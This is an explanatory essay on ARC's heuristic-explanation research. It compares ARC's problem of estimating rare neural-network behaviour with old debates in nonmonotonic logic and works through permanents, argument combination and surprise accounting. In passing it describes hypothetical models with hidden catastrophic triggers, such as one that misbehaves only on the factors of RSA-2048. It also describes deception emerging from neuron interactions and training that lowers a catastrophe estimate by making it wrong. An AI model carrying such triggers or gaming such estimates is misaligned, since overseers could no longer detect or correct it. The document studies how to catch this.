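As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proof or refutation of ARC's conjecture, or of a repaired version for neural networks. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Supporters could still propose a particular verifier and see whether anyone finds a circuit that has the property but that the verifier rejects whatever supporting argument it is given.

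The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever verifier that relies on sampling, in which case ARC would revise it. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanations it is looking for, and change its research direction.

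## Doing without agreement with human intuition

In the older project, researchers relied on human intuition both for examples to test their formalisms on and for judging which conclusions about those examples were right. According to the third premise, ARC can do without intuition because its explanations don't have to resemble the way people reason.

### Clyde and George

Intuition served the second purpose badly because experts' intuitions differed. Some of the clearest disagreements concerned inheritance networks, which are diagrams of default rules. In these networks, members of a class inherit its properties unless something more specific blocks the inheritance. In *A Clash of Intuitions* (1987), Touretzky, Horty and Thomason compared several formal definitions of inheritance that they considered equally sound but that led to different conclusions.

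One disputed network is about an elephant called Clyde. Touretzky and colleagues set beside it a network with the same arrows and different labels:

| Clyde's network | George's network |
|---|---|
| Clyde is a royal elephant. | George is a chaplain. |
| Clyde is an African elephant. | George is a marine. |
| Royal elephants and African elephants are elephants. | Chaplains and marines are normally men. |
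| Elephants are normally grey. | Men normally drink beer. |
| Royal elephants are normally not grey. | Chaplains normally don't drink beer. |

If Clyde were only a royal elephant, everyone would agree that he isn't grey, because the rule about royal elephants is more specific than the rule about elephants. But he is also an African elephant, which gives a second route to the conclusion that he is grey, since African elephants are elephants and elephants are grey. Touretzky's earlier system let the royal-elephant rule override only routes that skip over the class of royal elephants. The route through African elephants doesn't, so both conclusions stand and Clyde's colour is ambiguous. Erik Sandewall objected that African elephants are grey only because elephants are, and royal elephants are an exception to that, so under his rule Clyde isn't grey.

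Sandewall's rule seems right for Clyde. It also implies that George doesn't drink beer, but Touretzky and colleagues were less sure of that conclusion. Marines and chaplains are very different, and neither is much like the typical man. The researchers pointed out that the most relevant missing fact is how many marines drink.

A calculation with invented rates shows how much depends on this fact. Suppose that 75 percent of men and 30 percent of chaplains drink beer, and that being a marine and being a chaplain are independent, both among men who drink and among men who don't. Then

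odds(marine chaplain drinks) = odds(marine drinks) × odds(chaplain drinks) / odds(man drinks).

If marines drink at the same rate as other men, the odds for marines and for men in general cancel, and the probability that George drinks is the chaplains' 30 percent. This illustrates Sandewall's argument that a class that merely inherits a property adds no evidence. But if 95 percent of marines drink, the odds are 19 × (3/7) / 3, or 19 to 7, and the probability that George drinks is about 73 percent.

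The same diagram is therefore compatible with opposite answers, so no rule that uses only the arrows can be right in both cases. Researchers who consulted their intuition were drawing on knowledge of elephants and marines that the diagram left out. By contrast, the weights of a neural network and the stated distribution of its inputs give an ARC estimator all the information it needs to work out the network's average output, though it may lack the time to do so.

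Other disagreements were about what a default means. Suppose a network contains both "elephants are grey" and "elephants are not grey". In classical logic, the two statements are consistent as long as there are no elephants. Default logic lets a reasoner conclude that some elephants are grey and others are not. Touretzky's system rejected the network as inconsistent, because it makes no sense to believe both statements about the typical elephant.

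Sandewall suggested collecting problem networks in a catalogue, so that researchers could compare how formalisms handled each one. Touretzky and colleagues had in effect been doing this, and called such work "empirical", in quotation marks. A catalogue shows where two formalisms differ, but somebody still has to judge which is right. Touretzky and colleagues concluded that there might be no single best approach. Five years later, Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, were still examining difficulties in quite simple diagrams.

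### Explanations for an algorithm to read

Most research on interpreting neural networks aims for a partial explanation that people can understand. ARC wants a full explanation, which only an algorithm needs to be able to use. It imagines writing this explanation in a formal language, and the result might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

The calculations for random networks suggest what such an explanation might contain. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. If there is no time to calculate them all, an explanation could list the ones worth tracking. We would judge the list only by whether using it improves the estimates, since nobody would find it convincing or unconvincing on reading it.

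The estimator doesn't have to check the explanation either. In one version of the matching sampling principle, a second process builds the explanation during training. That version already requires the estimates to be accurate on average over the randomness of training, and ARC considers this a sufficient guarantee.

This freedom removes one way of checking an explanation. A person could assess a readable explanation, such as "a catastrophe requires three independent failures", even when nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. With an unreadable one, people have only the estimator's score, and there is no score for the rarest events in a real network. They would have to trust that an estimator that did well on the questions they could check also does well on the rest. That is uncomfortably similar to assuming that a model's unseen behaviour resembles its seen behaviour, which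 ARC forbids its estimators to do. Theorems about an estimator's error would reduce the need for such trust, but so far they cover only special cases such as wide random networks.

### Coherence and valid arguments

In 2022 ARC relied on intuition both to list the properties an estimator should have and to tell valid arguments from spurious ones. A numerical score such as squared error can justify at least some of those properties without appealing to intuition. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Suppose an estimator returns 2 for X, 3 for Y and 8 for X + Y, so that the last estimate is 3 more than the sum of the other two. Spreading this discrepancy evenly gives 3, 4 and 7, which lowers the total squared error by exactly 3, whatever X and Y really are. If they are 2 and 3, the total falls from 9 to 6. In general, removing a discrepancy of d lowers the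 total squared error by d²/3, so an estimator that breaks the rule is less accurate than the same estimator with this correction. Similarly, if someone proves that X is at least 0, replacing a negative estimate with 0 always reduces the error. The matching sampling principle doesn't list any of these properties as requirements.

A score can also replace much of the judgement about which arguments are valid. We can call a type of argument valid if using it lowers an estimator's average error over a stated family of questions, and spurious if it doesn't. This makes validity a matter of fact, but only for questions with checkable answers, such as how many twin primes there are below a billion. Mathematicians find the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many twin primes compelling, but no finite count could settle whether its conclusion is true. Replacing intuition with a score therefore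 means giving up part of the original problem.

### Joining statistics and logic

Examples like the twin primes left the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob unconvinced by ARC's agenda after a work trial there of about three months (*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, 2025). ARC seemed to want a single formalism that contained both statistical modelling and logical proof. Vaintrob thought that the two were separate, and that an example involving both was no evidence that such a formalism existed. Similarly, DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, but it doesn't follow that a single theory unites their fields. Simple independence assumptions often work in number theory, but this might be no deeper than the fact that π is often the right answer in a trigonometry exam.

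Vaintrob partly changed position after a conversation with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the neural-network version of the no-coincidence conjecture. Vaintrob's earlier view had left out the no-coincidence principle. Suppose one output bit of a circuit is always 0. The reason might be statistical. If the bit depends on only three input bits, there are eight cases, and a random function gives 0 in all of them with probability 1/256, which is small but not outrageous. Or the reason might be logical, for example if the bit reports counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there aren't any. Explaining all such regularities requires both kinds of reason, so the question of what counts as a reason does connect statistics and logic.

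The twin-prime example still seemed misleading to Vaintrob, who also thought that any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle would almost certainly be false or unprovable, because of cryptography or because some true statements have no proof. Vaintrob had sketched an argument that, under some assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to logic just gives ordinary logic, perhaps with more axioms. But this need not make heuristic arguments useless. Equations in whole numbers can also encode any logical sentence, and mathematicians still have special methods for solving them.

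ARC's results since then support only part of what it hoped for. Cumulant propagation and the methods for random formulas are statistical calculations. So far, no estimator that has matched sampling has needed to combine such a calculation with a logical reason like the one about the Riemann hypothesis.

### The meaning of "mechanistic"

Intuition still matters most in deciding whether an estimator is mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but says its researchers have "strong enough opinions" about what counts for the principle to guide their work. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on ARC's problem, says the word intuitively means "feels pretty different from sampling". This resembles the intuitive criteria that Touretzky and colleagues dealt with.

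An algorithm's steps alone don't determine whether it is mechanistic. In the Liouville function example from Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, the sampling estimator and the mechanistic one differ only in what they divide the same sum by. The mechanistic estimator's divisor is based on the presumption that values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Winer calls this correlation subjective, meaning it is the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. He acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about some subjective correlations.

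Winer also associates the word with a weaker property, that an estimator breaks a large object into pieces that are harmless both separately and together. Analysing a network one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception could arise from the way neurons interact even though no single neuron can deceive anyone. The pieces therefore have to be both simple and independent of one another, which again depends on a judgement about correlation.

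ARC's rough test, which it says is not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic estimator avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. Winer's estimator can wrongly fail this test because it may choose its numbers at random. More seriously, an estimator that relies on disguised sampling can wrongly pass.

An estimator could run the network on the same list of m inputs in every context and average the outputs. If the list is random, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by m, averaged over contexts, which is exactly what the principle allows for a budget of m runs. At least one list must do as well as the average list, and that list can be written into the explanation. The estimator then uses no randomness, takes an explanation as input and meets the requirements on time and error at that budget, but it still relies on the assumption that the other inputs resemble the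 listed ones. The limit on the explanation's length doesn't prevent this at moderate budgets, because the parameters of a network with a million 32-bit weights take up as much space as 32,000 inputs of 1,000 bits each.

A harder numerical test might exclude such tricks. ARC had hoped to require methods to do strictly better than sampling, until an OpenAI model found the counterexample to its stronger conjecture. Accuracy on rare events is another candidate, but it doesn't reliably favour mechanistic methods either. When Hilton's team tested methods on small language models with one to four layers, the best sampling-based methods beat those that used the network's internal structure, though both beat naive sampling.

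Christiano's definition of success in *Returning to ARC* suggests a better test. It includes answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling can't answer but that should be easy for anyone who understood how the model works. In ARC's example, a model behaves catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. ARC would like to be able to train this behaviour away even if nobody can factor the number.

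One could turn this into a contest in which a referee multiplies two secret primes and builds many networks that contain the product. Some of the networks misbehave when they receive the two primes as input, and others don't. Contestants have to estimate how often each network misbehaves on inputs that contain the primes. The referee can check the answers by running the networks, but contestants who can't factor the product can't produce any relevant inputs, so they can't estimate by sampling. An explanation that only lists inputs doesn't help them either, provided that its writer doesn't know the primes.

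This test would still require some judgement. A program written to look for multiplication inside a network might pass it but be unable to detect anything else, so someone would have to choose a wide enough range of hidden behaviours. The White-Box Estimation Challenge included no questions about such behaviours, because contestants could run its networks on as many relevant inputs as their budgets allowed.

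## Conflicting heuristic arguments and the multiple-extension problem

Measured error shows which of two estimates was better, but only after an estimator has produced them. An estimator given two reasonable arguments for different numbers needs a rule for combining them before it can produce an estimate. Researchers in nonmonotonic logic never agreed on such a rule for conflicting default conclusions, and of all the obstacles they met, this one seems the most likely to stop ARC too.

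### The Nixon diamond

The standard example of the multiple-extension problem concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally aren't. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, writes this as two facts and two default rules. Applying the Quaker rule first leads to the conclusion that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. Applying the Republican rule first leads to the opposite conclusion, which blocks the Quaker rule. The rules therefore support two extensions, each consistent in itself. The example is known as the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

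The conflict over Tweety the penguin is easier to resolve, because penguins are a kind of bird and the more specific rule can take priority. Neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other, so neither rule is more specific. The shooting of Fred has the same difficulty. By default, things stay as they are, so a loaded gun stays loaded and a living man stays alive. When someone fires the gun at Fred, these two defaults conflict. In one extension he dies, and in another the gun has somehow become unloaded. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, which made this example well known, Hanks and McDermott (1986) complained that researchers had rarely tested whether their logics gave the expected results on practical problems.

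A credulous reasoner picks one extension and accepts everything in it. People often do this, and Horty considers it sensible, but it can't define what follows from the facts, because two reasoners may pick different extensions. Another credulous policy is to accept whatever appears in at least one extension, which means accepting both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

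Researchers disagree even about what the sceptical policy should accept. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, that Republicans are normally hawks, and that doves and hawks are both politically extreme. Nixon is then politically extreme in both extensions, but for incompatible reasons. Several researchers thought that a sceptic should accept such "floating" conclusions. Horty disagreed, and imagined a man whose dying parents have half a million dollars each. His brother writes that the man will inherit their mother's money but not their father's, and his sister writes the reverse. Both letters imply that he will get half a million. But one of these normally reliable siblings must be wrong about both wills, and if one can be so wrong, perhaps the other is too. Horty therefore doubted that the man should rely on the inheritance to put down a large deposit on a yacht.

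### Two estimates of one permanent

Christiano and colleagues expected heuristic arguments to conflict in a similar way. They want an estimator to weigh both arguments if Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it is false. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC later used permanents to study how an estimator might do so. A matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 0) shows the difficulty. There are two ways to choose one entry from each row without choosing two from the same column, and the products of the chosen entries are 2 × 0 and 2 × 1. The permanent is the sum of these products, 2, which is twice their average.

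One argument works along the rows. The entry from the first row is 2 on average, and the entry from the second row is 1/2. If one presumes that the two are independent, the average product is 1, so the estimate is

2 × (2 × 1/2) = 2.

Another argument works down the columns, whose entries average 3/2 and 1. The same presumption now gives

2 × (3/2 × 1) = 3.

For an n × n matrix, the two estimates are n!/nⁿ times the product of the row sums and n!/nⁿ times the product of the column sums.

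The row argument leaves out the constraint that the entries must come from different columns, and the column argument leaves out the constraint that they must come from different rows. The row estimate happens to be exact here because the two entries in the first row are equal. If we transpose the matrix, the permanent is still 2, but the row estimate becomes 3 and the column estimate becomes 2. So there is no general reason to prefer one argument, just as there is none to prefer the rule about Quakers.

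An estimator has to return a number, so it can't suspend judgement as a sceptic does. It also can't safely report that the answer lies between the two estimates. For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), both arguments estimate the permanent as 1/2, but it is 1.

The Nixon diamond, like the diagram about George the chaplain, leaves out the fact that would settle the question, whereas the matrix contains everything needed to calculate its permanent. The two arguments about the permanent conflict only because each ignores something to save computation. There is therefore a right answer, though finding it may be infeasible for a large matrix.

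### The principle of unpredictable errors

ARC looked to probability theory for a rule for combining arguments. By the law of iterated expectations, people who reason correctly with probabilities can't predict the direction in which new information will move their estimates. If they could, they would already have adjusted their estimates. ARC's principle of unpredictable errors applies this idea to heuristic estimators, which should not be able to predict their own errors.

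Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. Without calculating any of them, one would guess 4.5 for each digit and 90 for the sum. An argument that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and an argument that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum. Before the first argument, the expected value of the next estimate should have been 90.

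Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y in the light of a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a part of Π. The requirement, which ARC calls iterated estimation, is then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A second requirement, error orthogonality, rules out subtler patterns. If X is another quantity, and Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π, then

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

In other words, the estimator should estimate zero correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of X. If it estimated a nonzero correlation, it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of its estimate of X.

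Both requirements are hard to use because they are about the estimator's estimates of its own output. They don't constrain its estimates for simple questions whose formulas don't contain its own code. An estimator might also satisfy them trivially, by returning its current estimate whenever someone asks it to predict what it would estimate given a larger set of arguments.

ARC therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a stated distribution of questions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

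E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0.

With X = 1, this means that f is right on average. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce the mean squared error. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ makes it exact. An estimator given the row and column arguments should be accurate with respect to the estimate from each. Linear regression, which finds the best weighted sum of its predictors, is always accurate with respect to each of them.

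### Why ARC rejected accuracy

ARC first tried accuracy on products of normal variables with mean 0 and known covariances. The average of such a product is a sum over all the ways to pair up the variables. For four variables it is

Cov(Z₁, Z₂)Cov(Z₃, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₃)Cov(Z₂, Z₄) + Cov(Z₁, Z₄)Cov(Z₂, Z₃).

Twenty variables have about 655 million pairings, but an argument can sometimes add up many of them at once. For example, sorting the variables into five groups of four and pairing them only within groups gives 243 pairings, and multiplying five three-term sums covers them all.

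Suppose that two arguments of this kind each cover k pairings, and that they share s of them. If the covariances are independent standard normal numbers, the best weight for each argument's total is

k/(k + s).

The weights are 1 if the arguments share nothing, which means adding the totals, and 1/2 if they cover the same pairings, which means averaging them. The right way to combine two arguments therefore depends on how much they overlap. ARC proved that calculating the overlap is #P-hard in general, and it conjectures that no other method could merge such arguments both quickly and accurately.

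Two arguments can sometimes be merged approximately by drawing pairings at random from the first, counting how many also belong to the second, and using the result in a regression. But the number of samples needed can be exponentially large when the two arguments are almost the same. ARC knew of a likely way around this, but expected the resulting estimates to contain unnecessary noise.

With permanents, the regression weights are easy to calculate, but the combined estimates can be inaccurate. ARC set the weights using matrices with independent standard normal entries. For 2 × 2 matrices, the best combination is 2/3 of the row estimate plus 2/3 of the column estimate, which gives 3.33 for the example above, further from the true value than either estimate alone.

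A third estimate presumes that the entries come from anywhere in the matrix, regardless of rows and columns. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it is an eighth of the square of the sum of all the entries, or 3.125 in the example. The best regression on all three estimates is the row estimate plus the column estimate minus the matrix-sum estimate, plus 1/2, which comes to 2.375. But for the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), this regression gives −1.5, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. ARC could repair this only artificially, for example by returning the same constant for every matrix without negative entries, which would ignore all three arguments.

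There is a more natural merge for such matrices. Start from the matrix-sum estimate of 3.125. Requiring different rows changes it to 2, a factor of 0.64, and requiring different columns changes it to 3, a factor of 0.96. If one applies both corrections, the estimate is

3.125 × 0.64 × 0.96 = 1.92.

This is the row estimate times the column estimate, divided by the matrix-sum estimate. It is never negative when all the entries are nonnegative, but it doesn't satisfy the accuracy property, which is designed for sums, not products.

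The table compares these rules on the example, whose permanent is 2, and on two families of 2 × 2 matrices, one with standard normal entries and one where each entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Rule | Estimate for the example | Mean squared error, normal entries | Mean squared error, entries 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row estimate alone | 2 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Column estimate alone | 3 | 1 | 0.063 |
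| Plain average of the two | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.047 |
| Regression on the two | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.097 |
| Regression on all three | 2.375 | 0.5 | 0.164 |
| Row × column ÷ matrix sum | 1.92 | infinite | 0.034 |

The regressions are the best rules for normal entries and the worst for entries of 0 or 1. The last rule fails for normal entries because it can divide by a number close to zero. The problem gets worse for larger matrices. For a 10 × 10 matrix of ones, the row and column estimates are both exactly right, but the regression on the two nearly doubles them. This is because the two estimates are almost unrelated among matrices of that size with normal entries, where it is best to add them.

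One could fit a new regression to matrices of zeros and ones, but then someone has to decide which family a given matrix belongs to. ARC regarded this arbitrary choice of distribution as perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy, and rejected accuracy as a formalization of the principle. It still thought a good estimator should satisfy some formalization of the principle, but had none to propose.

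The properties that ARC had already formalized leave several answers open, as a set of conflicting default rules does. For example, Eric Neyman, a co-author of both papers, had described an algorithm for Boolean circuits that respects proofs, and its estimate for a sum equals the sum of its estimates for the parts. But uninformative arguments change its answers.

### One-sided arguments

The arguments so far were meant to get the answer right. Christiano and colleagues also considered what happens when someone selects arguments to mislead. Even an argument offered in good faith can make an estimate worse. Suppose that A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and that the estimator starts from 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate further from it.

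Someone who chooses which terms to reveal can distort the estimate far more. If a million terms are each +0.001 or −0.001 at random, their sum is typically about 1 in size, but revealing only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500. Every step is valid, so checking the arguments one by one won't expose the bias.

For some infinite sums, the estimate may never settle, even with an unlimited supply of arguments. If the x-th term is 1/x^0.75 with a random sign, the sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to negative infinity. However many terms someone has revealed, they can still push the estimate as high or as low as they like by revealing more terms of one sign. Christiano and colleagues constructed a similar example in which the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, yet the estimate can swing between those limits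 forever.

A debate between two sides doesn't solve this either. Suppose each term's numerator is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so it is still 0 on average. Two debaters take turns, one revealing positive terms and the other negative terms. The positive terms are rarer, so that debater has to go further along the series to find them, but their larger numerators more than make up for this. The estimate grows without limit, though the true sum is finite.

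To correct for this kind of selection, an estimator would have to account for who chose the arguments and why, which ARC's definition leaves out. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem affected only badly behaved quantities like these. They wrote that if it affected arbitrary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

### Averaging and ranking the arguments

The most obvious reply is that numerical estimates, unlike conclusions about Nixon, can be averaged. If two estimates differ by d, the squared error of their average is the average of their squared errors minus d²/4. In the example, the squared errors of 0 and 1 average 0.5, while the averaged estimate of 2.5 has a squared error of 0.25. An estimator can therefore always fall back on averaging, which does at least as well in expected squared error as picking one of the two arguments at random, the numerical equivalent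 of a credulous reasoner's choice.

Averaging is safe but often wasteful. When two arguments calculate separate parts of a sum, averaging them counts only half of each part. The average also depends on how many arguments there are, so including the column argument twice in different forms moves it from 2.5 to 2.67. An estimator can discard exact copies, but recognizing the same argument in a different form requires measuring how much the arguments overlap, the problem ARC found to be #P-hard.

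Measuring error helps more, because people can test each rule for combining arguments on an agreed family of questions and keep the most accurate one. But people still have to choose the family, and the results in the table show how much depends on that choice.

### One explanation per model

Since 2025, ARC has avoided much of the problem by changing its goal. It now wants an estimator for each computing budget and a single explanation for each model that must work for typical questions about that model, rather than one estimator that can combine any set of arguments from any source. Alice and Bob no longer submit rival arguments, because whoever or whatever produces the explanation must settle their disagreement first. The explanation's average error measures how well this was done.

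This change also deals with the simplest one-sided arguments, because nobody can tailor the explanation to a randomly chosen context. The explanation could still be badly misleading about a few contexts.

Conflicts can also arise within a single explanation. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that an explanation lists a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and another of 0.9 between Y and Z. It doesn't mention X and Z, so the estimator presumes a covariance of 0. The estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

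1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible for a square. The two listed facts are true, and the default is reasonable by itself, but the three can't hold together. Here there is a good way out. If one presumes that X and Z are related only through Y, their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fast way to do the same for higher-order correlations.

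The estimators that work best so far mostly avoid such conflicts. According to Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda, many of its algorithms express the answer as a combination of terms that there is no reason to think are correlated. These terms don't overlap, so their contributions can be added. The permanents of random sign matrices are the clearest case. A trained network may not split into such terms. An explanation could include weights for combining its parts, but something would have to find them, and for the products of normal variables, ARC expected that an estimator would need advice about every pair of arguments.

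ARC's intended use also reintroduces selection in one direction, because ARC hopes to train a model until the estimated probability of a catastrophe is acceptably small. Such training favours any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that make it wrong. Training selects the model itself, so this can happen even if nobody chooses misleading arguments. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for every setting of the parameters, so an estimator could in theory withstand this pressure if its explanation were updated to match every change to the model. ARC has yet to show this for a trained network.

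## Description length as a measure of explanation quality

A search for a single explanation of a whole model needs a score for comparing candidates. One option is squared error for a given amount of computing, but this measures an explanation only through an estimator that can use it. In 2024, before adopting sampling as its baseline, ARC proposed scoring the explanation itself by how many bits it saves in describing what a computation does. This score does not require a human to judge whether the explanation is convincing.

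### Two-part descriptions

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of the data, provided that the description includes the model. For a model H and data x, the length in bits is

L(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H)).

L(H) is the length of the model's description. The other term is the length of the data's description once the model is known. An outcome the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of one in a million takes about 20.

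Suppose that 1,000 coin tosses produce 900 heads. Encoding the tosses takes 1,000 bits if the model is a fair coin. If the model is a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, encoding them takes 469 bits, and stating the number of heads adds about 10, for a total of about 479. A model that lists every toss leaves nothing else to encode, but the list itself takes 1,000 bits, so the biased coin is the best of the three.

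Kolmogorov complexity removes the restriction to a particular class of models. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it in a fixed programming language. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself.

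### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies the same reasoning to the behaviour of a computation. By default, one presumes that the outputs are random, and then calculates

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The surprise of an explanation measures, in bits, how much had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work.

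Suppose a circuit returns 0 on all 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. If we assume that its outputs are fair coin flips, this behaviour carries 1,024 bits of surprise. One explanation is that the last gate is an AND and one of its inputs is always 0, so the circuit can never return 1. This leaves no surprise, so if the explanation takes 20 bits to state, the total description length falls from 1,024 bits to 20. Stating only that the last gate is an AND explains less. It takes 1 bit if AND and OR were equally likely, and it raises the probability of a 0 to 3/4, which leaves about 425 bits of surprise.

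ARC's example is a circuit with eight input bits. The inputs enter two trees of seven gates each, one above the other, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs 1 on all 256 inputs. ARC explains this in stages, each adding to the one before.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
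| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. One finds the pattern of NOT gates by comparing each gate input in the top tree with the matching input in the bottom tree. In the eight pairs where the circuit's inputs enter the trees, exactly one input has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. These 15 pairs add 15 bits.

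Matching signals therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If they enter gates of different kinds, one an AND and the other an OR, the outputs are opposites too. If the gates are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Without knowing the gates, one presumes that the two cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves at each layer and is −1/8 when the signals reach the last gate. The probability that both signals are 0 is then 1/4 − 1/32 = 7/32, so the OR outputs 1 with probability 25/32, or about 0.78.

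In the last pattern, the bottom tree has an OR wherever the top tree has an AND, and an AND wherever the top tree has an OR. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom tree therefore always outputs the opposite of the top tree, so the OR of their outputs is always 1.

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top tree at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two, so a simpler explanation could exist only by chance. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

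The total is less reliable for finding an explanation than for judging a finished one. The pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. Adding the pattern of AND and OR gates first worsens it, from 107.25 bits to 114.25, because that pattern doesn't help predict the output until one also knows about the NOT gates. A search that accepted only improvements would therefore reject the AND and OR pattern at that stage.

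Surprise accounting settles some questions that would otherwise require human judgment. For example, if a network has memorized a set of unrelated facts, a lookup table counts as an explanation of its behaviour under this measure, unless an explanation based on how the network generalizes has lower total surprise. For a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random by design, the best explanation is probably just to treat them as random.

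Measuring surprise in bits also suits rare events better than squared error does. An estimator that gives a catastrophe zero probability incurs infinite surprise if one occurs. If it estimates 10⁻¹⁸ when the true probability is 10⁻⁶, each catastrophe adds about 60 bits of surprise instead of 20. But nobody can add up the surprise over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no catastrophe.

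### Proofs and estimates for a small transformer

ARC published surprise accounting together with a comparison of proofs and heuristic explanations on a trained network. It had funded the work on proofs, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, with 8,320 parameters each, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They worked out that the networks give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most.

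They then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, using 102 strategies. The longest proof, which runs a network on all 16.8 million inputs, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent. A "cubic" proof shows that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the rest. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Proofs that used everything Gross and colleagues knew about how the networks work took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70 percent.

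The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they simplify the network, and each simplification leaves a small error that looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. To do better, they would have had to prove that the errors have no structure that makes them add up. ARC thinks proofs of this kind are unworkable for large networks, and prefers to presume there is no such structure until someone points it out.

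Gabriel Wu did this for the same model in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), while visiting ARC. The calculation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs.

The comparison somewhat favours the estimator, because a lower bound is low by design and comes with a guarantee, while an estimate can be wrong in either direction. The two methods also measured slightly different things. Wu estimated the average probability the model gives to the right answer, and only for inputs with four different numbers, about 91 percent of all inputs.

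The result supports approximating errors rather than bounding them, but it did not test surprise accounting. Wu found it confusing to separate the estimator from the explanation in this case and treated them as one object, so there was no separate explanation whose bits could be counted. ARC has since turned to even smaller trained networks, the AlgZoo models.

Bits would still be useful in such comparisons. The shortest proofs take one-sixteenth as much computing as the cubic proof, but the accuracy they guarantee is 25 percentage points lower, and the results don't determine whether that is a good tradeoff. Surprise accounting uses bits to measure both the explanation and what it fails to explain, so the two can be added.

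### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. An object's Kolmogorov complexity differs between any two programming languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a network with a trillion parameters, but it can change which description of a small object is shorter. Suppose a language has no words for gates and needs 1,100 bits to define them. The 20-bit remark about the last gate then takes 1,120 bits, which is longer than a 1,024-bit list of the circuit's outputs.

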